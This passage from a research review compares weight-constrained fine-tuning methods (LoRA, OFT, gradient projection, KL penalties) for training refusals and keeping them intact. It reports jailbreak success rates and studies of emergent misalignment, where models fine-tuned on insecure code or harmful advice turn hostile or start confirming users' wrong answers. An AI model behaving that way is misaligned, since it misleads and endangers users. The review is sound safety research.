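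Another experiment trained in three rounds, adding new types of jailbreak each time, as a developer might after each round of testing. With LoRA, attack success on Llama fell from 18.30% to 1.50%, while MMLU fell by less than a point. Full fine-tuning with DPO ended with 8.65% attack success and lost ten points on MMLU. The two methods differ in training objective as well as weight constraint, so the difference in results can't be attributed to LoRA alone.

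Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, took three models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer and trained each to refuse harmful requests. They then tested the models on direct harmful questions, but not jailbreaks, and on mathematics, science and programming. LoRA reached about the same safety as full fine-tuning and kept reasoning performance close to the original level, with slight drops on some tests.

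The standard code for the programming tests begins each answer for the model with a sentence announcing a Python script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed this opening, partly because it forced the fully fine-tuned model to write code when it would often have refused. They suspect that the opening explains why an earlier study found high programming scores after full safety fine-tuning. If so, the model could still program, and much of its apparent loss of programming ability came from refusals.

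Rank-1 updates were enough to train refusals. In the 14-billion-parameter model, they balanced safety and reasoning as well as higher-rank updates did, or better. Changing only the middle third of the layers often worked nearly as well as changing all of them. Rotating a weight matrix in a single plane changes it by a rank-2 update, so a very restricted form of OFT might also install refusals, and testing this would take little compute.

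LoRA does not always do so little damage. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that it gave a poor balance between safety and usefulness in Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model without special training in reasoning. Sun and colleagues trained the same Llama and Qwen models as Mou and colleagues, but on a different set of 10,000 safety examples, and found that LoRA did more damage than full fine-tuning on some tests. Llama lost 16 points on IFEval after supervised training with LoRA, compared with 10 after full fine-tuning, and the figures for Qwen were similar. The training data and settings evidently matter as much as whether LoRA is used.

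Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain LoRA's successes with a simplified linear model. The safety data in it contain only slight noise along the input directions that the old task uses. Full fine-tuning, run until it converges, removes the weights that respond to that noise and so erases the old task. LoRA at rank r can change only r directions, and it uses them for the new task first. Any surplus goes to erasing the old one. The loss on the old task is then at most about

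C × Δ/D,

where Δ is the surplus rank, D measures how many directions the old task is spread over, and C is the loss of a model that always outputs zero. With a surplus of 3 and an old task spread over 100 directions, the loss is at most about 3% of C. Reasoning plausibly uses many directions, and simpler abilities fewer, which could explain the failure on the small model. But the proof assumes that the old and new tasks use perpendicular input directions, so it can't serve as evidence that safety and reasoning are separate in a real model.

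### How perpendicular the safety updates are

Mou and colleagues attribute LoRA's results to the geometry of its updates. For each weight matrix, they calculated the cosine between each of the original matrix's eight leading input-side singular vectors and each of the update's. The largest cosine was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

A weight update that acts only on directions perpendicular to an input doesn't change the output for that input. If harmless prompts mostly use the original matrix's leading directions, an update perpendicular to those directions should barely affect the outputs for those prompts. Measurements of the hidden states, the vectors passed between layers, fit this account. LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers, yet moved the hidden states less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks.

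The separation is weaker than the title's "orthogonal subspace" suggests. Eight directions are a tiny fraction of the thousands a layer responds to. A square matrix of full rank responds to every direction, so no nonzero update could be perpendicular to all of them. A cosine below 0.1 is also close to chance, since the largest cosine across all the matrices would be about 0.06 for random directions in a model of Llama's size. LoRA's updates therefore avoid the leading directions hardly more than random updates would, and full fine-tuning's large overlap with them is the unusual finding.

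Xue and Mirzasoleiman also found less overlap for LoRA than for full fine-tuning in most parts of their largest model, though the difference was sometimes small. To test whether reducing the overlap helps, they took a finished LoRA update and removed everything along the 64 leading singular directions of the original matrix, on both the input and output sides. This made the model less safe, evidently because some of the safety training had depended on those directions, which were supposed to be separate from it. They had to enlarge the rest of the update to compensate. The adjusted model had a slightly better balance of safety and ability on three tests and a slightly worse one on the fourth.

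### Projecting away from protected directions

Subspace projection ensures that an update is perpendicular to chosen directions. It is "orthogonal" only in this sense, and unlike OFT, it can change the neurons' lengths and the angles between them.

Sun and colleagues' method, orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA), starts with small sets of examples of abilities worth keeping. In the main experiments these were 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones. For each set, the training program calculates the gradient gᵢ, the direction in which a change to the weights raises the loss on those examples fastest. After a small change Δθ to the weights, the new loss is approximately

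Lᵢ(θ + Δθ) ≈ Lᵢ(θ) + gᵢ · Δθ.

If Δθ is perpendicular to gᵢ, the last term is zero and the ability should survive the step. The program converts the gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1, the columns of a matrix U. It then calculates the safety gradient g and subtracts the part that lies along them:

g̃ = g − UUᵀg.

Suppose a model has only two weights and the gradient for truthfulness is (0, 2), so the protected direction is (0, 1). A safety gradient of (3, 4) then becomes (3, 0), and the training step changes the first weight but not the second. Of the directions that meet the constraint, this one reduces the safety loss fastest.

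The guarantee is only approximate and local, because real steps have a finite size and the gradients change as the weights move. The program therefore recalculates the protected directions every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 in supervised training. When Sun and colleagues calculated them only once, Qwen's accuracy on SimpleQA was 1.50%, about the same as with no protection (1.57%). With regular updates it was 3.35%, close to the original model's 3.33%.

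The choice of directions also mattered. Protecting only helpfulness left the SimpleQA score at 1.94%, while protecting only truthfulness raised it to 3.17%. This is good evidence that the method protects what its examples represent, so abilities without examples may get no protection.

The table shows the results of supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. StrongREJECT measures safe responses to harmful requests.

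| Model and training | StrongREJECT | IFEval (%) | SimpleQA (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 44.83 | 64.33 | 3.33 | 73.50 |
| No projection | 95.53 | 51.94 | 0.53 | 72.14 |
| OGPSA | 97.14 | 63.96 | 3.03 | 70.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 56.59 | 67.28 | 1.90 | 71.07 |
| No projection | 99.87 | 43.25 | 0.28 | 69.00 |
| OGPSA | 94.48 | 57.67 | 3.28 | 70.00 |

Projection preserved 12 to 14 more points of instruction following in both models. Qwen's safety barely declined, but Llama did five points worse on StrongREJECT and scored 45.8 instead of 59.4 on another safety test.

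The method looks better than this on Sun and colleagues' summary measure, the average relative change across ten tests, which rose from 33.98% to 42.74% for Qwen and from 19.74% to 32.98% for Llama. But most of Qwen's increase comes from SimpleQA, where the models score so low that a three-point gain is a very large relative improvement. That test accounts for 7.5 of Qwen's 8.8 points. For Llama it contributes 15.8 points, more than the whole increase. Sun and colleagues advise against relying on the average alone. Even the three-point gain may come from fewer "I don't know" answers and not from recovered knowledge.

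The projection did not make the safety training easier to defeat with adversarial prompts, at least under the one automated attack that Sun and colleagues tried on Qwen. After supervised training, the attack succeeded 32% of the time without projection and 26% with it. After DPO, it succeeded 54% of the time without projection and 24% with it.

Other methods, including KeepLoRA, which is in PEFT-Arena, protect directions of the weight matrix that they can find without examples of old abilities. OPLoRA keeps LoRA updates perpendicular to the matrix's top singular vectors on both the input and output sides throughout training, which guarantees that those vectors and their singular values stay exactly the same. OFT preserves the singular values but not the input-side vectors.

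### Whether safety has directions of its own

If safety occupied its own set of directions in the weights, developers could train it without changing anything else and later protect it by keeping other updates out of those directions. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and took the principal directions of the difference. They did the same with base models they had fine-tuned only on safe answers. They then fine-tuned the aligned and safety-tuned models on mathematics or on harmful answers and compared the new updates with these directions.

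The harmful updates were no more concentrated in the supposed safety directions than the mathematics updates were, and neither was more concentrated there than in random directions. But keeping only the part of an update that lay along these directions improved mathematics more than keeping an equally large random part, and it also made harmful training more harmful. Any change along them seems to have a large effect on behavior.

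Filtering also failed to remove the harmful effects of training while keeping the useful ones. Ponkshe and colleagues trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then filtered some directions out of the update. In Qwen2.5-3B, the unfiltered update raised accuracy on GSM8K from 61% to 73% and raised a harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 1.47 to 1.99. Filtering out half of the directions left accuracy at 65% and harmfulness at 1.69, which is about a third of the accuracy gain and two fifths of the increase in harmfulness.

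They then compared the principal directions of whole updates. In the safety-tuned models, the safety updates overlapped more with the mathematics updates than with the harmful-training updates. One would expect the reverse, since safety training and harmful training push the same behavior in opposite directions. Using DPO for the safety training gave the same results.

This comparison has a weakness, because harmful training could disrupt refusals through many different changes that need not share directions with the original safety update. The filtering results are stronger evidence because they directly test the selective filtering that a separate safety subspace would make possible. However, the harmfulness scores in the Qwen models moved so little that a moderately selective filter would be hard to detect.

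Mou and colleagues' findings conflict with these results less than the two titles suggest. They compared safety updates with the leading directions of the original weights, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues compared them with updates from other training. A LoRA update can barely disturb existing abilities and still use directions that later mathematics training also needs.

The evidence supports the modest claim that developers can often train a model to refuse with little loss of other abilities, by choosing among the many weight updates that would produce refusals. LoRA and OGPSA depend only on this claim. A defense that tries to protect refusals by filtering later updates depends on the stronger claim that safety occupies its own region of the weights, which the evidence does not support.

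## Penalties on outputs instead of weights

LoRA and OFT restrict how training can change a model's weights, while a KL penalty discourages changes to its outputs. Developers commonly use a KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback, so anyone arguing for OFT in alignment training has to show that rotation provides a benefit beyond that of the penalty.

### The price of changing an answer

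Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a trained model π and a reference model π₀, it is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π₀(y)],

summed over every possible answer y to a prompt. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose the reference model complies with a harmful request 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time, and training makes the split 50/50. Counting complying and refusing as the only two answers, the divergence is

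0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

If the trained model refused every time, KL(π‖π₀) would be log(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats. KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. KL(π₀‖π) is 0.37 nats for the 50/50 split and infinite if the trained model always refuses, because it then gives no probability to an answer the reference model usually gave.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximizes the expected reward minus β times the divergence:

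J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π₀).

The reward function r scores each answer, and β sets how much is subtracted from that score per nat of KL divergence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the penalty, the best possible model gives only the highest-scoring answers, even if the reward function is perfect. They connect this to the loss of fluency and variety that researchers had seen in several text-generation tasks.

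### Old answers keep some probability

The best distribution for this objective has a simple formula. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The quantities π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) generally don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z, gives a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then becomes J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π = π*. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

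The optimum reweights the reference model's answers without adding new ones or reducing any to zero probability. Two answers with the same reward keep their relative odds, so if the reward depends only on whether the model refuses, the balance between polite and curt refusals stays the same.

In practice, an old answer can still become too rare to notice. If refusing gets a reward of 1 and complying gets 0, a β of about 0.46 produces the 50/50 split. A β of 0.1 reduces compliance to 0.04%, and a β of 0.05 reduces it to one in 54 million. The formula also describes an ideal case. A real network shares its weights across all prompts, so training on one prompt can change its answers to others.

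### Equal-sized updates, unequal effects

For small weight changes, the KL divergence has a convenient approximation. If δ is the change in the weights, the divergence is zero at δ = 0, which is also its minimum, so its slope there is zero too. The first term left is quadratic:

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ.

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to changes in each direction in weight space. It is the average of ggᵀ over answers sampled from the model, where g is the gradient of an answer's log-probability. If a model has two weights and F is diagonal with entries 100 and 0.01, changing the first weight by 0.01 produces a KL divergence of about 0.005 nats between the old and new outputs. Changing the second weight by the same amount produces a divergence ten thousand times smaller.

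The approximation fails for large changes. If a single weight sets the log-odds of refusing, the penalty for raising refusals from 10% to 11% is 0.00054 nats, and the formula gives 0.00051. The penalty for raising them from 10% to 50% is 0.51 nats, but the formula gives 0.22.

A rotation can incur a small or large KL penalty. Suppose the two outputs of the layer with neurons (3,0) and (0,1) are the model's scores for complying and refusing. The input (1,0) then gives scores of 3 and 0, which a softmax converts to a 95% chance of complying.

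| Rotation of the neurons | Scores | Chance of complying | KL from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0) | 95% | 0 |
| 10 degrees | (2.95, −0.17) | 96% | 0.0003 |
| 90 degrees | (0, −1) | 73% | 0.27 |
| 90 degrees the other way | (0, 1) | 27% | 1.66 |

All four layers have the same neuron lengths, angles and singular values, so OFT permits all of them. The two 90-degree rotations also move the weights equally far, yet one changes the outputs six times as much as the other. A KL penalty would discourage the layers that change the outputs most, but it would allow any change to the neurons' lengths and angles that didn't affect the outputs.

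### Which prompts the penalty covers

A KL penalty protects only the prompts on which the training program computes it, plus whatever others happen to move with them. In reinforcement learning, these are usually the prompts of the new task. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that this is the wrong place to measure it, because forgetting happens on the old tasks. They prove that the change in average reward on an old task is at most

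B √(HD/2),

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and D is the average divergence per token on the old task's prompts. With a reward between 0 and 1, answers of up to 100 tokens and a divergence of 0.0002 nats per token, accuracy can fall by at most 10 points. With answers of up to 1,000 tokens the limit is 32 points, so the guarantee is weak for long answers.

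Luo and colleagues trained models that handle both images and text on five reasoning tasks in a row. They report that a penalty on the current task slowed learning without consistently improving final accuracy across three model sizes. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the penalty raised average accuracy at the end of training from 48.5% to 52.2%. Accuracy just after each task averaged 59.3% without the penalty and 58.7% with it, so the loss by the end shrank from 10.9 points to 6.5.

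Their own method needs no old data. It penalizes movement in the weights that changed most during earlier tasks, which they use as a rough substitute for the Fisher matrix. Final accuracy rose to 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for the best competing method. Protecting an equally large random set of weights gave only 56.2%, so the choice of weights mattered. The successful version penalized the absolute size of each change. Penalizing the square of each change, as the Fisher formula implies, gave only 57.4%. The Fisher approximation therefore helps explain which weights to protect, but not why the absolute penalty worked so much better.

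A penalty on the new task's own examples can also hinder learning. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested this by teaching new facts to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. At a strength of 0.1, the model learned about as much as with no penalty, but at 0.3 and above it learned substantially less. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) avoids this problem by computing the penalty on general instructions unrelated to the new facts.

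### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) claim in *RL's Razor* that divergence on the new task predicts forgetting of the old ones, which is surprising given these limits. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use with GRPO and supervised fine-tuning, using many training settings for each. At the same performance on the new task, GRPO damaged old abilities much less than supervised fine-tuning, even without a KL penalty.

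To find out why, they built a network small enough to train to convergence many times. They pretrained it on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd. Any even digit counted as a correct answer to a picture of an even digit, so many different output distributions could score perfectly. They measured forgetting on the clothing pictures and tested how well different measures of change predicted it.

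| Measure of change | Share of variation in forgetting explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| KL(π₀‖π) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(π‖π₀) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Weight change, weighted by the Fisher matrix | 0.58 |
| Weight change, largest singular value | 0.58 |
| Change in activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

In the language models, KL(π₀‖π) explained 71% of the variation. This divergence becomes infinite when a model stops giving an old answer altogether. The usual penalty uses the reverse order, KL(π‖π₀).

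The weak results for weight changes fit Joshi and colleagues' findings, but these results don't directly test the idea behind OFT, because none of the measures tracks the angles between neurons. The Fisher-weighted measure might have been expected to do better, since Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the Fisher matrix on inputs from the old task. Perhaps the weight changes were too large for the approximation to be accurate.

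They also tested whether divergence causes forgetting. They calculated which of the perfectly scoring labelings was closest to the original network's outputs, then trained on it. For example, if the original network labeled a picture of a 4 as "4" with 60% probability, "8" with 20% and "9" with 20%, the closest correct labels would be "4" 75% of the time and "8" 25% of the time. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence of causation than the correlations, though it comes from a very small network.

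On this account, reinforcement learning stays close to the original model because it is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on answers it has just written. Training can only reinforce answers that the model already gives fairly often. Keeping just the correct ones yields the original distribution with the wrong answers removed, which π* also approaches as β shrinks toward zero. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training, the family that includes GRPO, converges to the closest perfect solution. However, the proof assumes that any blend of two available models is also available, which is not generally true of neural networks.

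In another comparison, on chemistry, two on-policy methods caused less forgetting than two methods that used fixed answers. Training on wrong answers as well made little difference.

### Disputes over the on-policy account

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also finds that on-policy data protects old abilities, but it reports a weaker link between divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and tasks. Even within one model, a given divergence can come with very different amounts of forgetting on different tasks. Llama 3.2 1B diverged by 70.6 nats when it learned arithmetic puzzles with GRPO, and it lost nothing on other tasks. After supervised training on its own correct MMLU answers, it diverged by only 39.3 nats, but its score on other tasks fell by 34.6 points.

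They also ran GRPO with β set to 0.05 and to zero. The two versions learned about the same amount and forgot about the same amount, except when Llama models trained on instruction following. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise found that the standard penalty had only a modest effect. This is compatible with *RL's Razor*, since a penalty for moving away from the starting model would change little if on-policy training already keeps the model close to it.

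Chen and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model was a single curve, the simulated version of reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than the simulated version of supervised training. When the model had two curves, the reinforcement learning version moved the second toward the new task and left the first nearly intact, while the supervised version took probability away from the old-knowledge curve. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a similar result when the two curves are far apart. But in Chen and colleagues' simulation, reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

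In the main challenge from 2026, Joshi and colleagues dispute that on-policy training is what prevents forgetting. In their MMLU experiment with Llama, the gentler supervised run caused no forgetting and matched GRPO on the new task. They also compared supervised training with self-distillation, tuning both methods for learning and retention together. Self-distillation is an on-policy method in which the model writes an answer and then learns from a copy of itself that has seen the correct answer.

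| Task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Both methods gained 28.5 points on tool use, but the on-policy method kept a clear advantage on the bar exam. When Joshi and colleagues limited the loss to three points, the on-policy method gained 18.5 points on the exam, compared with 7.3 for supervised training. The on-policy method also tolerated a wider range of learning rates.

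These results weaken the claim that supervised training must cause forgetting, but they do not settle whether divergence predicts forgetting. The gentler runs may have caused less forgetting because they changed the model's outputs less. Joshi and colleagues looked for warning signs in the weight changes and the training loss, so they did not test this explanation.

### Learning a task without its side effects

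Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, tested a KL penalty on dispositions. They wanted a model to learn a task without also picking up the bad habits that the training data encourages. They limited their examples of good behavior to less than a quarter the size of the task data, and these examples did not cover all the situations they tested.

In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained to give harmful medical advice, which normally produces emergent misalignment. Success meant giving bad advice on medical questions and behaving well on everything else. The examples of good behavior were about 300 helpful, honest and harmless answers. A judge model scored answers from 0 to 100, and those below 80 counted as misaligned because the original model never scored that low.

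Adding the good examples to the training data did not help, and general alignment fell slightly. Giving them more weight did help, but the model then learned the medical task less well. A KL penalty computed on the same examples gave a better balance, as did DPO with pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. The penalty may work better because it compares the probabilities of every possible next token, while ordinary training on an example uses only the token that comes next. Mixing in a more diverse set of safety examples worked better, so the earlier failure was partly due to the choice of examples.

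Three of the other methods used subspace projection. SafeLoRA projects LoRA updates onto directions calculated from the difference between an aligned model and its base model, and it did worse than the other methods in the comparison. O-LoRA, which trains separate tasks in perpendicular low-rank subspaces, did so badly that Azarbal and colleagues left it out of their plots. The third method removed the part of each task update that lay along the gradients of the good examples. This is Sun and colleagues' operation with the roles reversed, so that it protects alignment from task training.

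In the second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on greatest common divisor problems. In some training examples, a user proposed an answer, which was always right, and asked for confirmation. The model got better at mathematics but also began to confirm wrong answers that it could have corrected, including answers about medicine and capital cities. The good examples showed an assistant correcting false claims about capital cities. Gradient projection gave the best balance, and the KL penalty was also promising. SafeLoRA again did poorly, perhaps because its directions reflect refusals more than honesty toward users. The ranking is uncertain because each method had only six runs and the error margins were wide.

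The choice of examples mattered as much as the method. Only examples about common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers about common divisors, which fits the idea that a penalty covers little beyond its own prompts. In a simpler test of data mixing, the researchers taught Gemma a rule for assigning colors to points. Each prompt included a trigger word from one of seven categories. When they reversed the rule for words describing positive emotions, accuracy on the other categories fell from 100% to zero. Adding one word from another category usually preserved accuracy on little more than that word, while adding five also helped some categories absent from the added data.

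### Combining a penalty with a rotation

No experiment appears to compare a KL penalty with OFT directly in a language model. Huang and colleagues include reinforcement learning in PEFT-Arena, but they don't test the penalty in separate runs. None of Azarbal and colleagues' seven methods rotates the weights.

RoPO, the preference-training method from Yang and colleagues, comes closest to a comparison because it combines the two constraints. It rotates the weights but keeps DPO's loss, which is derived from the KL-penalized objective. Its advantage over DPO is therefore evidence that adding a rotation to an implicit KL constraint helps. None of the runs used the rotation without the KL constraint, so the results can't show which constraint is stronger alone.

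DPO's implicit constraint is also weaker than the formula for π* suggests. That formula keeps every answer that was possible under π₀ possible as long as rewards are finite, but DPO's implied reward for a rejected answer, β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] up to a per-prompt constant, has no lower limit. A second constraint might therefore be useful.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness of Vision-Language Models through Orthogonality Learning and Self-Regularization*, applied OFT to CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and added a loss that keeps outputs close to those of the pretrained model. They added the loss because rotation alone generalized less well to kinds of objects absent from the fine-tuning data, so preserving the angles between neurons was evidently not enough to preserve that ability. The full method improved accuracy on new classes by 13.3% on average across 11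 datasets, but the method also included training on images with parts cut out, so this figure does not isolate the effect of the output penalty.

A direct test would apply the same refusal training to a language model in four ways: with a rotation, with a KL penalty on general prompts, with both, and with neither. Comparing the resulting models at equal refusal rates, on knowledge questions unrelated to the penalty's prompts, would show whether the rotation protects any knowledge that the penalty does not.

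## Constraining later fine-tuning of a model that is already aligned

Developers who release a model's weights or sell fine-tuning as a service can't be sure how later training will affect the model's dispositions. Constraining that training might protect those dispositions, but it could also do harm, because a method that can make only a few kinds of change may fit the new data by altering the model's general behavior. The clearest example comes from research on emergent misalignment.

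### LoRA and full fine-tuning on insecure code

Betley and colleagues trained models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The examples contained no statement of harmful intent, but the trained models sometimes gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code, a result they called emergent misalignment. GPT-4o did this about 20% of the time, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, trained with LoRA, did it about 5% of the time.

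Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, compared LoRA at rank 32 with full fine-tuning on the same data. They trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B and sampled from each at least 800 answers to eight open-ended questions. An answer counted as misaligned only if a judge model rated it both harmful and coherent.

| Training | Instruction-tuned model: misaligned (%) | Base model: misaligned (%) |
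|---|---|---|
| LoRA, insecure code | 3.41 | 1.84 |
| Full, insecure code | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Full, good medical advice | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Full, harmful medical advice | 22.12 | 21.25 |

The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning on insecure code held across four training seeds. Full fine-tuning made the model answer many of the questions in code, which could have hidden misalignment. But when Drake and Eberstadt counted only coherent prose answers, the misalignment rate stayed at or below 1.6% across a range of learning rates and training lengths.

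Full fine-tuning is clearly not safe in general, since full fine-tuning on harmful medical advice made the model misbehave on unrelated questions. Drake and Eberstadt did not train on that advice with LoRA, so the two methods can't be compared on it. The gap between the methods on insecure code may also be specific to this model. Earlier researchers misaligned GPT-4o with full fine-tuning on insecure code, and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models showed little misalignment at any LoRA rank.

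Among the LoRA runs, misalignment fell as the rank rose, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Each figure comes from a single run.

Drake and Eberstadt computed a "persona direction" by subtracting the model's average activations during aligned answers from its average activations during misaligned answers. They then measured the cosine between this direction and the shift in activations that fine-tuning caused on a fixed set of prompts. LoRA moved the model toward the misaligned persona, with a cosine of +0.17 at rank 1 and +0.05 at rank 64, while full fine-tuning moved it away, with a cosine of −0.10.

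Full fine-tuning moved the model away from the persona by nearly the same amount on secure code (an average cosine of −0.065) as on insecure code (−0.073), so the movement away is a general effect of full fine-tuning on this model rather than a response to insecure code. LoRA's movement toward the persona is more specific to insecure code, because LoRA training on secure code caused almost no movement toward it.

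The direction affects behavior. When it was added to the activations of a different Qwen model, which shared only its pretraining with the first, 2.83% of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. When Drake and Eberstadt removed a medically misaligned model's own persona direction from its middle-to-late activations, its misalignment fell from 21.4% to 9.8%.

### A change of character as the cheaper solution

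Drake and Eberstadt attribute these results to how much the method limits specialized changes to the weights. A pretrained model can already imitate malicious characters, who would plausibly write insecure code. Strengthening such a character takes only a simple change to the weights, but it affects answers on every subject. Learning to write insecure code while behaving normally elsewhere takes a more specialized change. If the rank is too low for that, the broad change of character is the easiest way to lower the training loss. Full fine-tuning can make the specialized change, so the broad one is unnecessary.

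On this account, giving harmful medical advice is closer to general misbehavior than writing insecure code is, so a model trained to give such advice becomes misaligned even when its training is loosely constrained. Explicit harmfulness alone doesn't explain the difference. Raters found extreme sports advice the most openly harmful, but it produced only 6.4% misalignment under full fine-tuning.

The best evidence for the account is how the training loss changes as activations move toward the persona. Before training, the loss on insecure code fell with a slope of −0.52, while moving in a random direction barely changed it. After full fine-tuning the slope was −0.004, so adopting the persona no longer helped. However, the slope on secure code before training was −0.37. Most of the persona's apparent usefulness was therefore not specific to insecure code, and LoRA training on secure code did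 not misalign the model. The account also relies on a distance between tasks that Drake and Eberstadt could measure only weakly.

### Limiting the size or direction of the change

If any tight constraint pushed training toward a broad change of character, limiting the size of the weight change should have the same effect. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by adding a penalty, λ‖θ − θ₀‖², to full fine-tuning on insecure code, where θ₀ is the original weights and θ the new ones. As λ rose from zero to 0.01, misalignment went from 0.12% to 1.12% (from one answer in 800 to nine), and the model's rate of writing insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero.

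This suggests that rank matters more than size, but the test is weak. At the strongest penalty, the model no longer wrote insecure code, so it had no narrow skill that could lead to broader misalignment. Coherence also rose from 59% to 99%, which allowed more answers to count as misaligned. Because misalignment was already near zero without the penalty, the experiment can't show whether limiting the size of an update would prevent misalignment where it normally occurs.

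In a second experiment, which constrained direction, Drake and Eberstadt removed the persona direction from the later layers' activations at every step of rank-32 LoRA training, then tested the model without this intervention. They call this persona-orthogonal fine-tuning, though it projects activations rather than rotating weights. Misalignment was 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction and 4.75% with ordinary LoRA. The model still wrote insecure code in 8.0% of its coherent code answers, close to the 10.4% in the random control. The result comes from one run, but an earlier method of the same kind had reduced misalignment about tenfold in Qwen's coding model.

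Drake and Eberstadt found the opposite effect when they steered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's activations away from the persona while training it on harmful medical advice. Misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7% on average across three seeds, while steering along random directions left it at or below its usual level. They conclude that removing the persona works only when the training data is covertly harmful.

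That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the two experiments also differ in method. Removing a direction prevents training from using it. Steering away from a persona applies a steady push that training can counteract by strengthening the persona, and the added strength remains once the push stops. Isolating the effect of the data would require applying the same intervention to both datasets in the same model.

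In LoRA training, the most effective remedy they tried was to present the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise that the user had requested. This added no constraint to the training, and misalignment fell to zero in the instruction-tuned model. Azarbal and colleagues tested a KL penalty, which is another way to keep such learning narrow.

### How firm the effect of rank is

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, tested a similar hypothesis in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025). Its researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct at 18 LoRA ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds per rank. They expected misalignment to peak at intermediate ranks, because the model would learn too little at very low ranks and could learn the narrow skill at high ranks.

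Misalignment peaked near rank 50 and then fell, but the rates were only around 2%, and two of the questions accounted for most of the effect. Statistically significant misalignment also remained at the highest ranks, which a tight limit on capacity cannot explain. Full fine-tuning required more memory than the researchers had, so they could not run it for comparison.

Both studies found less misalignment at high ranks, but their results differ at low ranks. Drake and Eberstadt saw the most misalignment at rank 1, where the FAR.AI hypothesis predicts little. The studies used different versions of Qwen and different prompt formats, which could explain the difference. An explanation that fits either relationship between rank and misalignment still needs a prediction that would rule one of them out.

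In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question how robust emergent misalignment is. They reproduced it by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on harmful financial advice with LoRA. The model then seemed easy to realign and hard to misalign again, but much of this pattern disappeared when they matched the lengths of the safe and harmful answers. Earlier work had linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the LoRA weights, but in their experiments the two did not consistently occur together.

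Drake and Eberstadt trained LoRA and full fine-tuning on identical examples, so differences in answer length alone can't explain the gap between the two methods. But superficial features still affect the measured rates. In one of their comparisons, the same kind of LoRA model gave 4.8% misaligned answers in the plain format it was trained on and 2.1% in the usual chat format. Gaps of two or three points between methods are therefore unreliable unless they recur across formats and models.

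### Safety after ordinary fine-tuning

When the training data is harmless, the evidence mostly favors LoRA over full fine-tuning. For example, in Guo and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct kept nearly all its refusals after LoRA but lost most of them after full fine-tuning. A low-rank constraint can preserve refusals when the training data is harmless and still make broad misbehavior more likely when the data is covertly harmful.

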